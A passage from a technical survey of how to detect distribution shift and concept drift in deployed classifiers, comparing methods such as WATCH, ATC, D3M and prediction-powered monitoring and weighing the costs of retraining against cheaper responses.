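In the last row, the new inputs account for 2 points of the rise and the changed rule accounts for the other 3.7. The prediction is imprecise when few old inputs resemble the new ones. In Case 2, a small part of the old data gets almost all the weight, so 1,000 old labels give only about as much precision as 110 equally weighted ones.

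*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, avoids such extreme weights by comparing the old and new rules on inputs that are common in both periods. This method is the three-part split of the lost accuracy described earlier. Let g(x) be the domain classifier's probability that x is new, with equal numbers of old and new inputs. Each old example gets the weight g(x), and each new example gets the weight 1 − g(x). Inputs that clearly belong to one period therefore count for little, and no weight exceeds 1.

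The researchers tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia, without information on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed rule, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the inputs. The rule seemed to change because people in Maryland are better educated, which the model's features did not capture. Retraining on West Virginia data alone, with education added as a feature, raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

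In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or younger. The method attributed 17.2 points of loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and almost none to a change in the rule. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented but not the only group, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The largest part of the loss in this case, 5.2 points, also came from inputs that were rare in training, and the paper recommends new data for that kind of loss. Reweighting was enough because the training data included some older people. Breaking down the loss this way narrows the options, but the team still has to check what the old data contain.

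A further experiment shows that reducing input drift may barely improve a classifier's accuracy. It compared two ways of training a neural network on satellite images, one of which forces the network's internal features to look alike in old and new images. That method reduced the accuracy lost to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3 points. A drift detector on those features would have given a weaker signal, even though the network was hardly more accurate on new images than with the other method.

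The method compares only two periods at a time. It also requires a performance measure that is an average over individual cases, which rules out some common ones such as the F1 score.

### Betting against an unchanged rule

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies reweighting to one labelled example at a time. It gives each example a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as the distance between the predicted and true values. It then computes the share of earlier examples that the model predicted worse. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

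The program bets against this. It starts with a wealth of 1, and after each share p it multiplies its wealth by 1 + b(p − 0.5), where b is −1, 0 or 1. Setting b = −1 bets on bad predictions, so a share of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a share of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the wealth is called a martingale. The probability that it reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

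An ordinary martingale of this kind can also raise an alarm when the inputs change harmlessly. WATCH prevents this by giving more weight to earlier scores from inputs like the current ones. In a test on a survey of medical spending, a shift in the inputs made the model's 90% prediction intervals contain the true value more often than before. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. With real concept drift, the weighted version raised an alarm after 116 to 190 examples on average, depending on the dataset. A comparable method that monitored the loss directly took 537 to 803 examples.

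An alarm from WATCH can mean that the rule has changed or that the weights are wrong. To decide between them, WATCH runs another martingale on the inputs alone. If this second martingale detects nothing, WATCH diagnoses concept drift, and if both raise an alarm, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct. The diagnosis is wrong when the inputs and the rule change together, because WATCH would then attribute the alarm entirely to the inputs.

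### Oda's monitor and its three verdicts

A method that measures both changes at once comes from Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*. It pools equal numbers of labelled examples from the reference window and the current window, and uses Z for the window an example came from. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. By a standard rule of information theory,

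I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The left side is the information that an input and its label together give about which window they came from. The first term on the right is the information from the input alone, and the second is what the label adds once the input is known. If P(Y|X) is the same in both windows, the label adds nothing, so the second term is zero however much the input distribution has changed.

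To estimate the terms, Oda trains one classifier to guess the window from X and another to guess it from X and Y. Both are then tested on held-out data by their log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer. Guessing at random gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so

input part = ln 2 − loss(X)

rule part = loss(X) − loss(X, Y)

In Case 3, the input part is 0 and the rule part is about 0.16. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) proves that if every label is certain and the inputs haven't changed, the rule part divided by ln 2 equals the share of inputs whose label has changed.

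The same paper shows that a poor classifier for X can inflate the rule part and a poor classifier for X and Y can hide it. In Case 1, a logistic regression on x cannot detect that the classes have moved apart, but one on x and the label can. The monitor would therefore attribute a change of about 0.11 to the rule, when almost all of it is in the inputs.

The monitor turns the two numbers into one of three verdicts:

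- **Real**: the rule part is above its threshold and statistically significant. Oda recommends retraining.
- **Virtual**: only the input part is above its threshold. Oda recommends reweighting or recalibration.
- **Incomparable**: the input part exceeds 0.9 · ln 2, or 0.62, so the windows barely overlap. Oda recommends collecting data or choosing a new reference window.

The third verdict is needed because the two parts cannot add up to more than ln 2. Once the input part reaches 0.62, the rule part can be at most 0.07, even if every label that could be compared has changed. A small rule part is then no evidence that the rule has not changed.

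Oda tested the monitor on four kinds of artificial stream, with ten runs of each. Two (SEA and STAGGER) had a change of rule, one had a pure covariate shift, and one had no change. Each stream contained 20,000 examples, and any change came halfway through. The table shows the results at default settings. EDDM is a variant of DDM that monitors the distance between mistakes, and Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from the average error.

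| Detector | False alarms | Missed drifts | Correct type | Delay in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | – | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 (inputs only) | 0% | 100% of concept drift | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH (Oda's version) | 20% | 60% on SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

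The column for the correct type is less informative than it looks. Most of the other detectors don't identify the type of drift, so Oda counted every alarm from an error-based detector as "real" and every alarm from D3 as "virtual". The comparison of false alarms is fairer, because Oda also tried to tune each of the other detectors until it raised none on streams without drift. DDM and EDDM had no such setting, and the one for Page-Hinkley made it miss every SEA drift.

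WATCH was much faster where the drift was strong, with delays of 34 to 51 examples on STAGGER. After tuning, it missed three of five SEA drifts and raised false alarms on two of five new streams without drift. These figures come from very few runs of Oda's reconstruction of the program. Also, adapting to mild shifts, one of WATCH's purposes, does not count toward the benchmark score.

The perfect scores of Oda's monitor also rest on a small sample. With no false alarms in 40 runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and with no misses in 30 runs, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. Moving the limit for "incomparable" between 0.8 · ln 2 and 0.95 · ln 2 changed no result, so the streams never came close to it and the benchmark didn't test that verdict. Oda wrote both papers alone, and other researchers would need to repeat the comparison on real streams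 before a team could rely on these rates.

### Mixed drift and late labels

The evidence from real data is more modest. In the INSECTS recordings, a sensor measures mosquito wingbeats, and the classifier has to recognize species and sex without knowing the temperature. One version of the stream has five abrupt temperature changes. Oda found that both parts changed at all five, with the input part ranging from 0.26 to 0.31 and the rule part from 0.13 to 0.24.

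Such mixed drift makes sense here because temperature changes the wingbeat of each species, and a within-class shift like this generally alters both P(X) and P(Y|X). In a related test with two species, *Challenges in Benchmarking* found that separate classifiers for each temperature averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 84% for a single classifier for all temperatures. On mixed drift, Oda's monitor reports "real" whenever the rule part passes its threshold. That seems safer, but the verdict alone doesn't show that the inputs also changed, so a team should look at both numbers.

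The monitor can also detect a return to earlier conditions. Three of the six segments between the temperature changes had a rule part of at most 0.03 when Oda compared them with each other. A team that had kept the model from the earlier segment could try it again before training a new one.

The rule part needs labels from the current window, so late labels delay it. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 examples, the monitor detected real drift after 2,300 examples instead of 1,300, and with a delay of 2,000 it took 3,300. It detected covariate shift as fast as before because the input part needs no labels. In a mixed drift, the monitor might therefore report "virtual" at first and correct the verdict only when the labels arrive, so an early "virtual" is best treated as provisional.

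### A changed rule with the same boundary

Oda's advice to retrain after "real" drift is too broad for a team that cares only about wrong answers. The rule part responds to any change in P(Y|X), even if the best boundary stays the same. This happens when amateurs replace expert annotators. If the experts are right 99% of the time and the amateurs 70%, the rule part is about 0.10, more than half its value in Case 3, yet retraining on the amateurs' labels would probably make the model worse. WATCH has the same limitation because its null hypothesis is also that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. Comparing the old model with a candidate avoids this problem if the test labels are reliable.

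None of the methods that separate changes in the inputs from changes in the rule work where old and new inputs barely overlap. If a batch arrives around x = 10, where there was no training data, reweighting has no old examples to use and the decomposition by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky is invalid. WATCH can raise an alarm but cannot determine whether the rule differs there, and Oda's monitor should report "incomparable". An audit sample from the new region still measures the error there, because it compares the classifier's answers with the true labels and needs no old data.

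## Checking the classifier when labels are late or scarce

An audit sample requires somebody who can label recent inputs now. A bank that predicts defaults within 12 months has to wait a year for the labels, and a hospital may be able to pay for only a few expert labels a day. Some methods estimate the error, or test for a loss of accuracy, from unlabelled inputs alone. Others combine a few true labels with many predicted ones.

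### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a classifier gives its chosen answer a probability of 90%, the implied chance of a mistake is 10%. Averaging these chances over a batch of unlabelled inputs gives an estimate of the error rate. The estimate is accurate if the probabilities are calibrated on the new inputs, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% are correct about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, and calibrating them on old data doesn't guarantee that they stay calibrated on new data.

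Average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs less from the probabilities. The team measures the error on labelled reference data, then finds the confidence threshold t for which

share of reference inputs with confidence below t = error on reference data

The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error on new data.

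In the example with two normal classes, the classifier gets about 23 of 1,000 reference inputs wrong. ATC therefore sets its threshold just above the 23 least confident answers, at a probability of about 70%. If both classes shift by 1, about 51 of 1,000 new inputs fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error of 5.1%, while the actual error is 8%. The table compares the two estimates for this and other changes, using probabilities that were exactly right before the change.

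| Change | Estimate from average confidence | ATC estimate | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: classes move apart | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13% |
| Case 2: inputs gather round 0 | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Case 3: inputs between 0 and 2 change class | 2.3% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Both classes shift by 1 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 8% |

In Case 1, a test of the inputs would raise an alarm, but both estimates fall, so a team would rightly leave the classifier alone. In Case 3, neither estimate changes. In Case 2, ATC's estimate is too high because ATC counts every answer below the threshold as wrong and every answer above it as right. These two inaccuracies cancel out on the reference data but not on the new inputs.

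Average confidence looks good here only because the classifier's probabilities were exactly right on the reference data. If its log-odds were 8x instead of the correct 4x, its average confidence would imply an error of 1.0% on that data, when the true error is 2.3%. The ATC estimates would stay the same, because with two classes they depend only on the order of the confidences.

This is probably why ATC did better in tests on neural networks. On natural variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Garg and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Both methods' estimates were much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. ATC was then off by 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, and average confidence by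 22 to 30.

Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare classes. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a fraud filter that passes every payment is 98% accurate, so its owner needs to know its sensitivity, the share of frauds it catches. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. A single confidence correction for all classes can match the overall accuracy while leaving both biases in place.

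Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class and averages several confidence measures. Across three image-classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. The sensitivity estimates also improved but were still off by 15.8 points, which is too much for most decisions about a fraud filter. The researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, so a team that has to choose in advance may get worse results.

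MOVAL assumes that the labelling rule and the population stay the same while the equipment or recording method changes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. For larger changes, Li and colleagues recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample, which is sensible for every method of this kind. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that methods designed to predict accuracy mostly beat methods borrowed from related problems. The borrowed methods sometimes did very well and sometimes failed badly, and a team without labels would not know which had happened.

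### Models that are made to disagree

A disagreement test trains a second model, called a critic, to match the deployed classifier's predictions on old inputs and differ from them on new ones. If the critic can do both, the classifier's predictions on the new inputs may be wrong, because another rule fits the old data about equally well. If it can't, the old data leave little doubt about the right answers to the new inputs.

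The result depends on how flexible the critic is. In the example with two normal classes, if a new batch arrives around x = 10, a critic with only one threshold can't assign it to the lower class without also disagreeing with the classifier on half of the old inputs. A critic that can add a second threshold at 7 agrees with the classifier on almost all the old inputs and disagrees on the whole new batch. The shift therefore looks dangerous when tested with the second critic, but safe with the first.

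A critic can also provide an upper limit on the error. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, build on a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, whose bound has this form:

new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs) + sampling term

The bound assumes that the same labelling rule applies to both sets of inputs, and that the critic's disagreement with the classifier grows at least as much as the true rule's does. It holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At that level, the sampling term is 8.7 percentage points with 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs, and 2.7 points with 10,000 of each. A bank with a tolerance of 1 point would need far more data for the bound to show that its filter is still good enough.

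Where old and new inputs overlap, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the classifier on similar inputs. Mishra and Liu found that the resulting critics disagree more than necessary, which makes the bound too pessimistic. They therefore give less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. In their experiments, this produced tighter bounds that were still reliable. The method assumes, however, that the classifier's error rate in the region of overlap is no higher than before. Zoom-in drift violates this assumption. When new inputs crowd around a slightly wrong learned boundary, the error rises in the region where the method discourages the critic from disagreeing.

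### D3M and its claim to ignore harmless shifts

D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, turns disagreement into an alarm that needs no current labels and no access to the training data after deployment. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give a neural network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a distribution of possible scores for each input. The classifier's answer comes from the average of this distribution. Random draws from it stand in for other models that would fit the training data about equally well. The procedure has three steps:

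1. Train the network and its last layer on labelled data.
2. Draw many batches from old inputs that were not used for training. For each batch, draw a number of alternative sets of answers, calculate what share of each set differs from the classifier's answers, and record the largest share.
3. After deployment, calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is among the top 10%, for example, of the recorded values.

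D3M raises an alarm only when disagreement increases. In Case 1, the inputs move away from the boundary, so the draws should agree more often and D3M should not raise an alarm. In Case 2, D3M should raise an alarm, and the error has risen, but retraining would not help.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where a shift was known to make the classifier worse: data on heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and lymph-node tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17). The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm for batches of 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier disagreement test that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring. The last two rows are distribution-only detectors.

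| Detector | Heart patients | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the deployed classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

D3M was less reliable than Detectron on two of the three datasets, and its detection rate for heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs. But it takes less computation to run and doesn't require a hospital to keep the patient records used for training on the monitoring system.

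The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts comes from hospital records. The researchers trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other detectors. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. These results are encouraging but cover only one harmless shift in one dataset.

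Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. If α is the chosen false-alarm rate, the actual rate under a harmless shift is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(−n · ε₀² + d))

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension of the model class, and ε₀ is a safety margin for the difference between training error and true error. The O( ) allows for a constant factor. The extra term is small only if n · ε₀² is much larger than d. With a margin of 1 percentage point, n must be well over 10,000 times d. A linear classifier with 20 features has a d of 21, so it would need well over 210,000 training examples. Large neural networks have a far higher d, so the limit is not useful in practice for the kind of model D3M monitors.

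The proof also concerns an idealized version of the method that searches every model with low error on the old data, whereas the actual program takes random draws from one network. In the proof, a shift counts as harmless only if none of these low-error models disagrees with the classifier more on the new inputs than on the old. A shift into an unfamiliar region can fail this condition even if all the classifier's answers there are right. According to the paper, most shifts count as harmful when the model class is very flexible. The claim that the method raises no alarm on harmless shifts therefore covers only those that leave little doubt about the right answers.

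D3M can also miss harmful shifts if the original classifier is poor. Many different models then fit the old data as well as the classifier does, and they may disagree with it so often on old inputs that new disagreement does not stand out. The paper proves that in that case the detection rate is only of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many new inputs the team collects.

Disagreement tests work less well with streaming decision trees than with neural networks. Such a test may copy the model, train the copies on recent inputs with the predicted labels flipped, and look for a change in how much the copies disagree. Neural networks adapt quickly enough for this to produce a signal. A streaming tree usually adds a split only after many examples, and its existing branches hold counts from a long history, so a small batch of flipped labels barely changes its predictions. The tests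 therefore perform poorly on ensembles of streaming trees, at least on the artificial streams used to compare them. Letting the trees rebuild their upper splits might help.

### A few true labels and many predicted ones

If a team can obtain even a few current labels, it can correct an estimate made from predicted labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues do this continuously in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). An auxiliary model predicts labels for a large number of current inputs, and a small random sample gets true labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

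error = apparent error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − apparent error) on labelled inputs

where the apparent error is the share of inputs on which the auxiliary model contradicts the classifier.

Suppose the auxiliary model disagrees with a fraud filter on 7% of 10,000 unlabelled payments. Investigators label another 200 payments and find that the filter got 16 of them wrong, or 8%, while the auxiliary model disagreed with it on 12, or 6%. The disagreement rate was 2 points below the true error rate on the labelled payments, so the corrected estimate for the filter's error rate is 9%. If the auxiliary model missed six of the filter's mistakes and disagreed with two of its correct answers, the margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 3.8 from the 200 labels alone.

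A bad auxiliary model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the model's average error is measured on the labelled sample and subtracted. This holds in Case 3 even if the auxiliary model has learned the same outdated rule as the classifier. The classifier's error measured against the predicted labels is then close to zero, but the true labels still show the 26% error. The method is about as precise as an ordinary audit sample in this case, because the predicted labels add almost no information.

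The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a stated tolerance. If the true average error never exceeds the original error by more than that tolerance, the probability of any alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, is below a limit the team chooses. Unlike D3M's guarantee, this one is about the actual error and holds for any kind of model or shift. But like an audit sample, it requires true labels for a random selection of current inputs.

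In the main experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step, with a false-alarm limit of 25%. As the researchers added more and more noise to a stream of images, the average error passed the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only true labels. With predicted labels, it therefore needed about 40 fewer true labels. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the average error passed the tolerance at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

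Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, which slows this monitor, like DDM, after a long period of good performance. A team investigating a particular alarm should restart the average at the suspected change.

An earlier attempt to save labels is CDSeer, the detector that Pham and colleagues developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson. It divides a window of recent inputs into clusters and asks experts to label a few from each, at most about 1% of the window. It then spreads these labels to similar inputs and trains an "inspector" model on the result. An error-based detector such as DDM counts how often the inspector and the deployed classifier disagree. (The paper's pseudocode counts agreement as an error, but its formula is correct.)

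On Ericsson's own data, CDSeer improved precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 57.1% over an earlier method while using 99% fewer labels. It also did about as well as a detector with all the labels. To save labels, CDSeer assumes that similar inputs have the same label. In Case 3, the new boundary runs through the middle of the upper class, so applying one label to that whole cluster could mislabel half of it. Unlike prediction-powered monitoring, CDSeer doesn't correct for the inspector's mistakes, so they can cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

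### The limit all label-free methods share

Confidence estimates, critics and D3M all fail in Case 3 because a pure change in P(Y|X) does not change the unlabelled data. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) found that feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, are more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than the input distribution is. They also fail in Case 3, because for a fixed model they depend only on the inputs.

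Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new inputs determine the new accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one P(Y|X). At the bank with 20% of its payments abroad, the fraud rates were 0.5% at home and 8% abroad, so the filter with the fewest errors passed every payment. Suppose the share of payments abroad now rises to 40%. Two explanations fit the new payment locations equally well but imply different errors. If customers are travelling more and the fraud rates haven't changed, the filter's error is 3.5%. If instead fraud has become more common while thieves and customers behave as before, fraud must now make up 35% of all payments, and the filter's error is 35% because it misses all of it.

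The paper on stock rankings, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, expresses the limit as a bound based on total variation distance. This distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a batch of N inputs before and after a change, a bound of this type means that

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

for every test that uses only scores computed from the inputs. With δ = 0, this is the blind spot described earlier. The condition concerns the whole batch. If each stock's features keep the same distribution but the stocks begin to move together, δ is above zero and a test might detect the change.

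In a test of the theorem on images, a summary of uncertainty scores from 10,000 images distinguished corrupted from clean batches with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5. On the stock data, a similar summary identified bad trading days with an AUC of only about 0.55.

The paper credits Gama, Hinder and their colleagues with the distinction underlying the impossibility result, and does not claim the result as new. It claims to add an analysis of small groups of correlated stocks, an interpretation for models that are refitted over time, the comparison with images, and a way to get around the limit by using early outcomes. The ranking model predicts returns over 20 trading days, but part of each return is known sooner. A monitor that used these partial returns reached an AUC of 0.796, and its alarms came a median of 25 trading days earlier than those of a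 measure based on complete returns. A lender could similarly watch for missed first payments instead of waiting a year for defaults, if those missed payments still predict default as they used to.

The table compares the methods by how many current labels they need and how they respond to the two kinds of change that matter most when judging an alarm.

| Method | Current labels needed | Main assumption | Harmless shift in the inputs | Pure concept drift |
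|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | None | Probabilities stay calibrated | Estimate stays low if confidence stays high | Estimate does not change |
| ATC | None | The old threshold still separates the right share of mistakes | Estimate stays low if confidence stays high | Estimate does not change |
| MOVAL | None; a small sample as a check | Corrections for each class still apply | Estimate stays low if confidence stays high | Estimate does not change |
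| Critic-based error bound | None | Same labelling rule; the critic is pessimistic enough | Bound may rise if the critic is flexible | Bound does not reflect the new errors |
| D3M | None | Same labelling rule; random draws represent the plausible models | Quiet if the draws still agree; may raise an alarm in unfamiliar regions | Alarms only at the false-alarm rate |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few at each step | Random, up-to-date labels | False alarms stay below the chosen limit | Detects a harmful change, given enough labels |
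| CDSeer | Up to about 1% of a window | Similar inputs share a label | The inspector's mistakes may cause an alarm | Detects the change if the labelled examples represent it |

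## Whether to retrain: costs, alternatives and a worked case

An estimate of the current error shows how much accuracy a classifier has lost. Whether to retrain also depends on how much of that loss a new model would recover and what the new model would cost.

### What retraining costs

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that retraining takes computing, energy and the time of the people who collect and clean the data and deploy the model, and that any new model brings some risk. Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, also count the predictions that a system delivers late or not at all while it updates. No standard price list exists because the amounts differ so much between applications.

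Labels can be the largest cost of retraining. In a chemical plant, sensors typically deliver readings every few seconds, but Žliobaitė and colleagues note that staff often have to measure the true values by hand in a laboratory. Labels for a sales forecast cost almost nothing, because the company records its actual sales anyway.

The best industry figures on computing come from *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 3,000 Google pipelines that trained more than 450,000 models in four months. Training took 20% of the computing time, so a team that counts only training could underestimate its computing bill by a factor of five.

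In the pipelines Xin and colleagues studied, only one in four retrainings led to a deployed model. A new model may not be deployed because it is no better than the old one, because it fails a validation check, or because the system limits how often it replaces models. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which runs would end in deployment, and found that skipping the rest could save up to half of the wasted computation without losing a deployed model. The figures do not show how much of the waste came from drift alarms. The pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, and such pipelines often retrain periodically whether or not anything has drifted.

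The cost of validation and approval depends on the stakes. Regol and colleagues include applications that require extensive validation among those where retraining is expensive. The old model stays in use until the checks are finished, so slow approval delays the benefit of retraining.

A more accurate model still makes some new errors. In the earlier comparison where both classes had shifted by 1, the candidate made about 5 new errors while correcting 34 old ones. If customers rely on answers the old model got right, a new error may do more harm than an old one, and the team should count new and old errors separately.

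Retraining can also discard data that are still valid. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) simulated a pure covariate shift in which the inputs keep moving along a fixed curved boundary and returning to where they started. A random forest that was retrained on the latest batch at every ADWIN alarm, 32 times on average, was 88% accurate. A forest that was never retrained was 90% accurate, probably because retraining discarded data from regions to which the inputs later returned.

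### The break-even rule

Let N be the number of decisions that the new model would make before its own replacement, e the cost of an error and c the cost of retraining. If the old model's error rate is E_old, keeping it costs N · e · E_old. Retraining costs N · e · E_new + c. Retraining is therefore cheaper if

N · e · (E_old − E_new) > c

or, equivalently, if the error falls by more than c / (N · e). Regol and colleagues use the same ratio, which they call α. With 1,000,000 decisions, 2 dollars per error and 30,000 dollars to retrain, the break-even point is 30,000 / 2,000,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

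The table applies these prices to the changes in the example with two normal classes.

| Change | Error that retraining could remove | Savings (dollars) | Savings minus cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: classes move apart | None | 0 | −30,000 |
| Case 2: inputs gather round 0 | None | 0 | −30,000 |
| Case 3: inputs between 0 and 2 change class | 25 points | 500,000 | 470,000 |
| Both classes shift by 0.2 | 0.2 points | 4,000 | −26,000 |
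| Both classes shift by 1 | 5.7 points | 114,000 | 84,000 |
| Zoom-in drift, with the learned boundary at 0.2 | 3 points | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Label shift: upper class falls to 10% | 1.1 points | 22,000 | −8,000 |

The fall in error has to be an average over all N decisions, which may differ from today's gap between the two models. If the inputs return to normal after a third of the period, the new model must be 4.5 points better while the shift lasts. If 200,000 decisions pass before the new model is ready, the break-even improvement rises to 1.9 points. If the old model is still getting worse, retraining is more worthwhile than it seems judging by today's gap.

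If some errors cost more than others, the team should multiply the number of errors of each kind by the cost of that kind, then add the results. Money already spent, for example on an audit sample, does not belong in c, because keeping the old model would not recover it.

### Cheaper responses

The rule compares retraining with doing nothing, but a cheaper response may capture most of the gain. Retraining is therefore worth its price only if it also beats the best cheaper option. In the last row of the table, retraining loses 8,000 dollars. A new threshold removes the same 1.1 points of error, and if the change takes 2,000 dollars of an engineer's time, the team gains 20,000 dollars.

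In Case 1, the team needs only to replace the reference window and, if it uses the scores as probabilities, recalibrate them.

In Case 2, a person could check the ambiguous inputs. Suppose each check costs 50 cents and the reviewer is always right. Checking an input then saves money on average if the classifier has more than a 25% chance of being wrong about it. This holds for inputs within about 0.27 of the boundary, which make up 42% of the total. Reviewing them costs about 209,000 dollars and prevents errors that would cost about 311,000 dollars, a net gain of roughly 100,000 dollars, whereas retraining would gain nothing.

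When inputs arrive from a region the training data did not cover, the team can't calculate the savings from retraining until it has labelled a sample. A few hundred labels are a cheap first step, and the team can reuse them for training if the error turns out to be high.

### Retraining after every alarm

Oda also used the artificial streams described earlier to test whether knowing the type of drift leads to better decisions. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs on SEA and STAGGER, where the rule changed, and on the stream with pure covariate shift. The last policy retrained only when Oda's monitor reported "real" drift.

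| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the model | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 |
| Retrain only after "real" drift | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 |

After the covariate shift, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. At the prices above, this gain is worth 4,000 dollars, so retraining would lose money if each label cost more than 2 dollars, even if everything else were free. After the changes of rule, retraining raised accuracy by 5 and 26 percentage points.

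The selective policy used no labels for retraining after the covariate shift, but its monitor had already needed labels from the current window to find that the rule had not changed. Oda does not count these labels. The policy therefore saves labels only if the monitor's labels arrive anyway or the monitor can work with fewer. The test also included only one kind of covariate shift. After the zoom-in drift in the table of savings, the policy would keep a model that retraining could improve by 3 points.

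False alarms can make frequent retraining harmful as well as expensive. On Vaquet and Hinder's artificial streams, which all had concept drift, more false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations and with lower error in two, both of which used ADWIN. The other eight showed no significant relation.

Every alarm in this experiment made the classifier start again, and the streams had only 1,000 examples. A team that keeps its old model until a new one tests better would avoid most of this damage. The correlation may also overstate the harm, because a stream that is hard to classify can produce both more errors and more false alarms. The results do not support ignoring alarms altogether, because a longer gap between the drift and the first alarm went with a higher error in 23 combinations and a lower one in only three.

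### The case for a schedule

A team could ignore alarms and retrain at fixed intervals. *The Window Dilemma* supports this with results from 11 real or partly real streams. It compares ten pairs, each made up of a drift detector and a simple classifier, against ordinary random forests that receive no drift signal. One forest retrained at fixed intervals on all the data so far, and another only on the latest data. These two forests had median ranks of 3 and 4 among 22 methods, while the best pair had a median rank of 9. Retraining did matter, since a forest that never retrained after the first 100 examples had a median rank of 14.

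An adaptive forest that replaces its trees when a detector finds drift did best overall, with a median rank of 2, but it had the advantage of learning from every example as it arrived. When the researchers made it update on the same schedule as the ordinary forests, it lost to at least one of them on every stream. On eight streams, the forest that kept all its old data beat the one that discarded old data. The exceptions were the electricity prices and two recordings of insects at changing temperatures.

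The paper argues that detectors which raise frequent alarms do well in such benchmarks because they keep the classifier trained on recent data, whether or not the drift is real. This is plausible, since neighbouring examples in a stream often resemble each other, but the experiments only partly support it. Resetting a naive Bayes classifier at fixed intervals gave a better median rank than resetting it at alarms from DDM or ADWIN. For streaming decision trees, however, both detectors did better than the fixed intervals.

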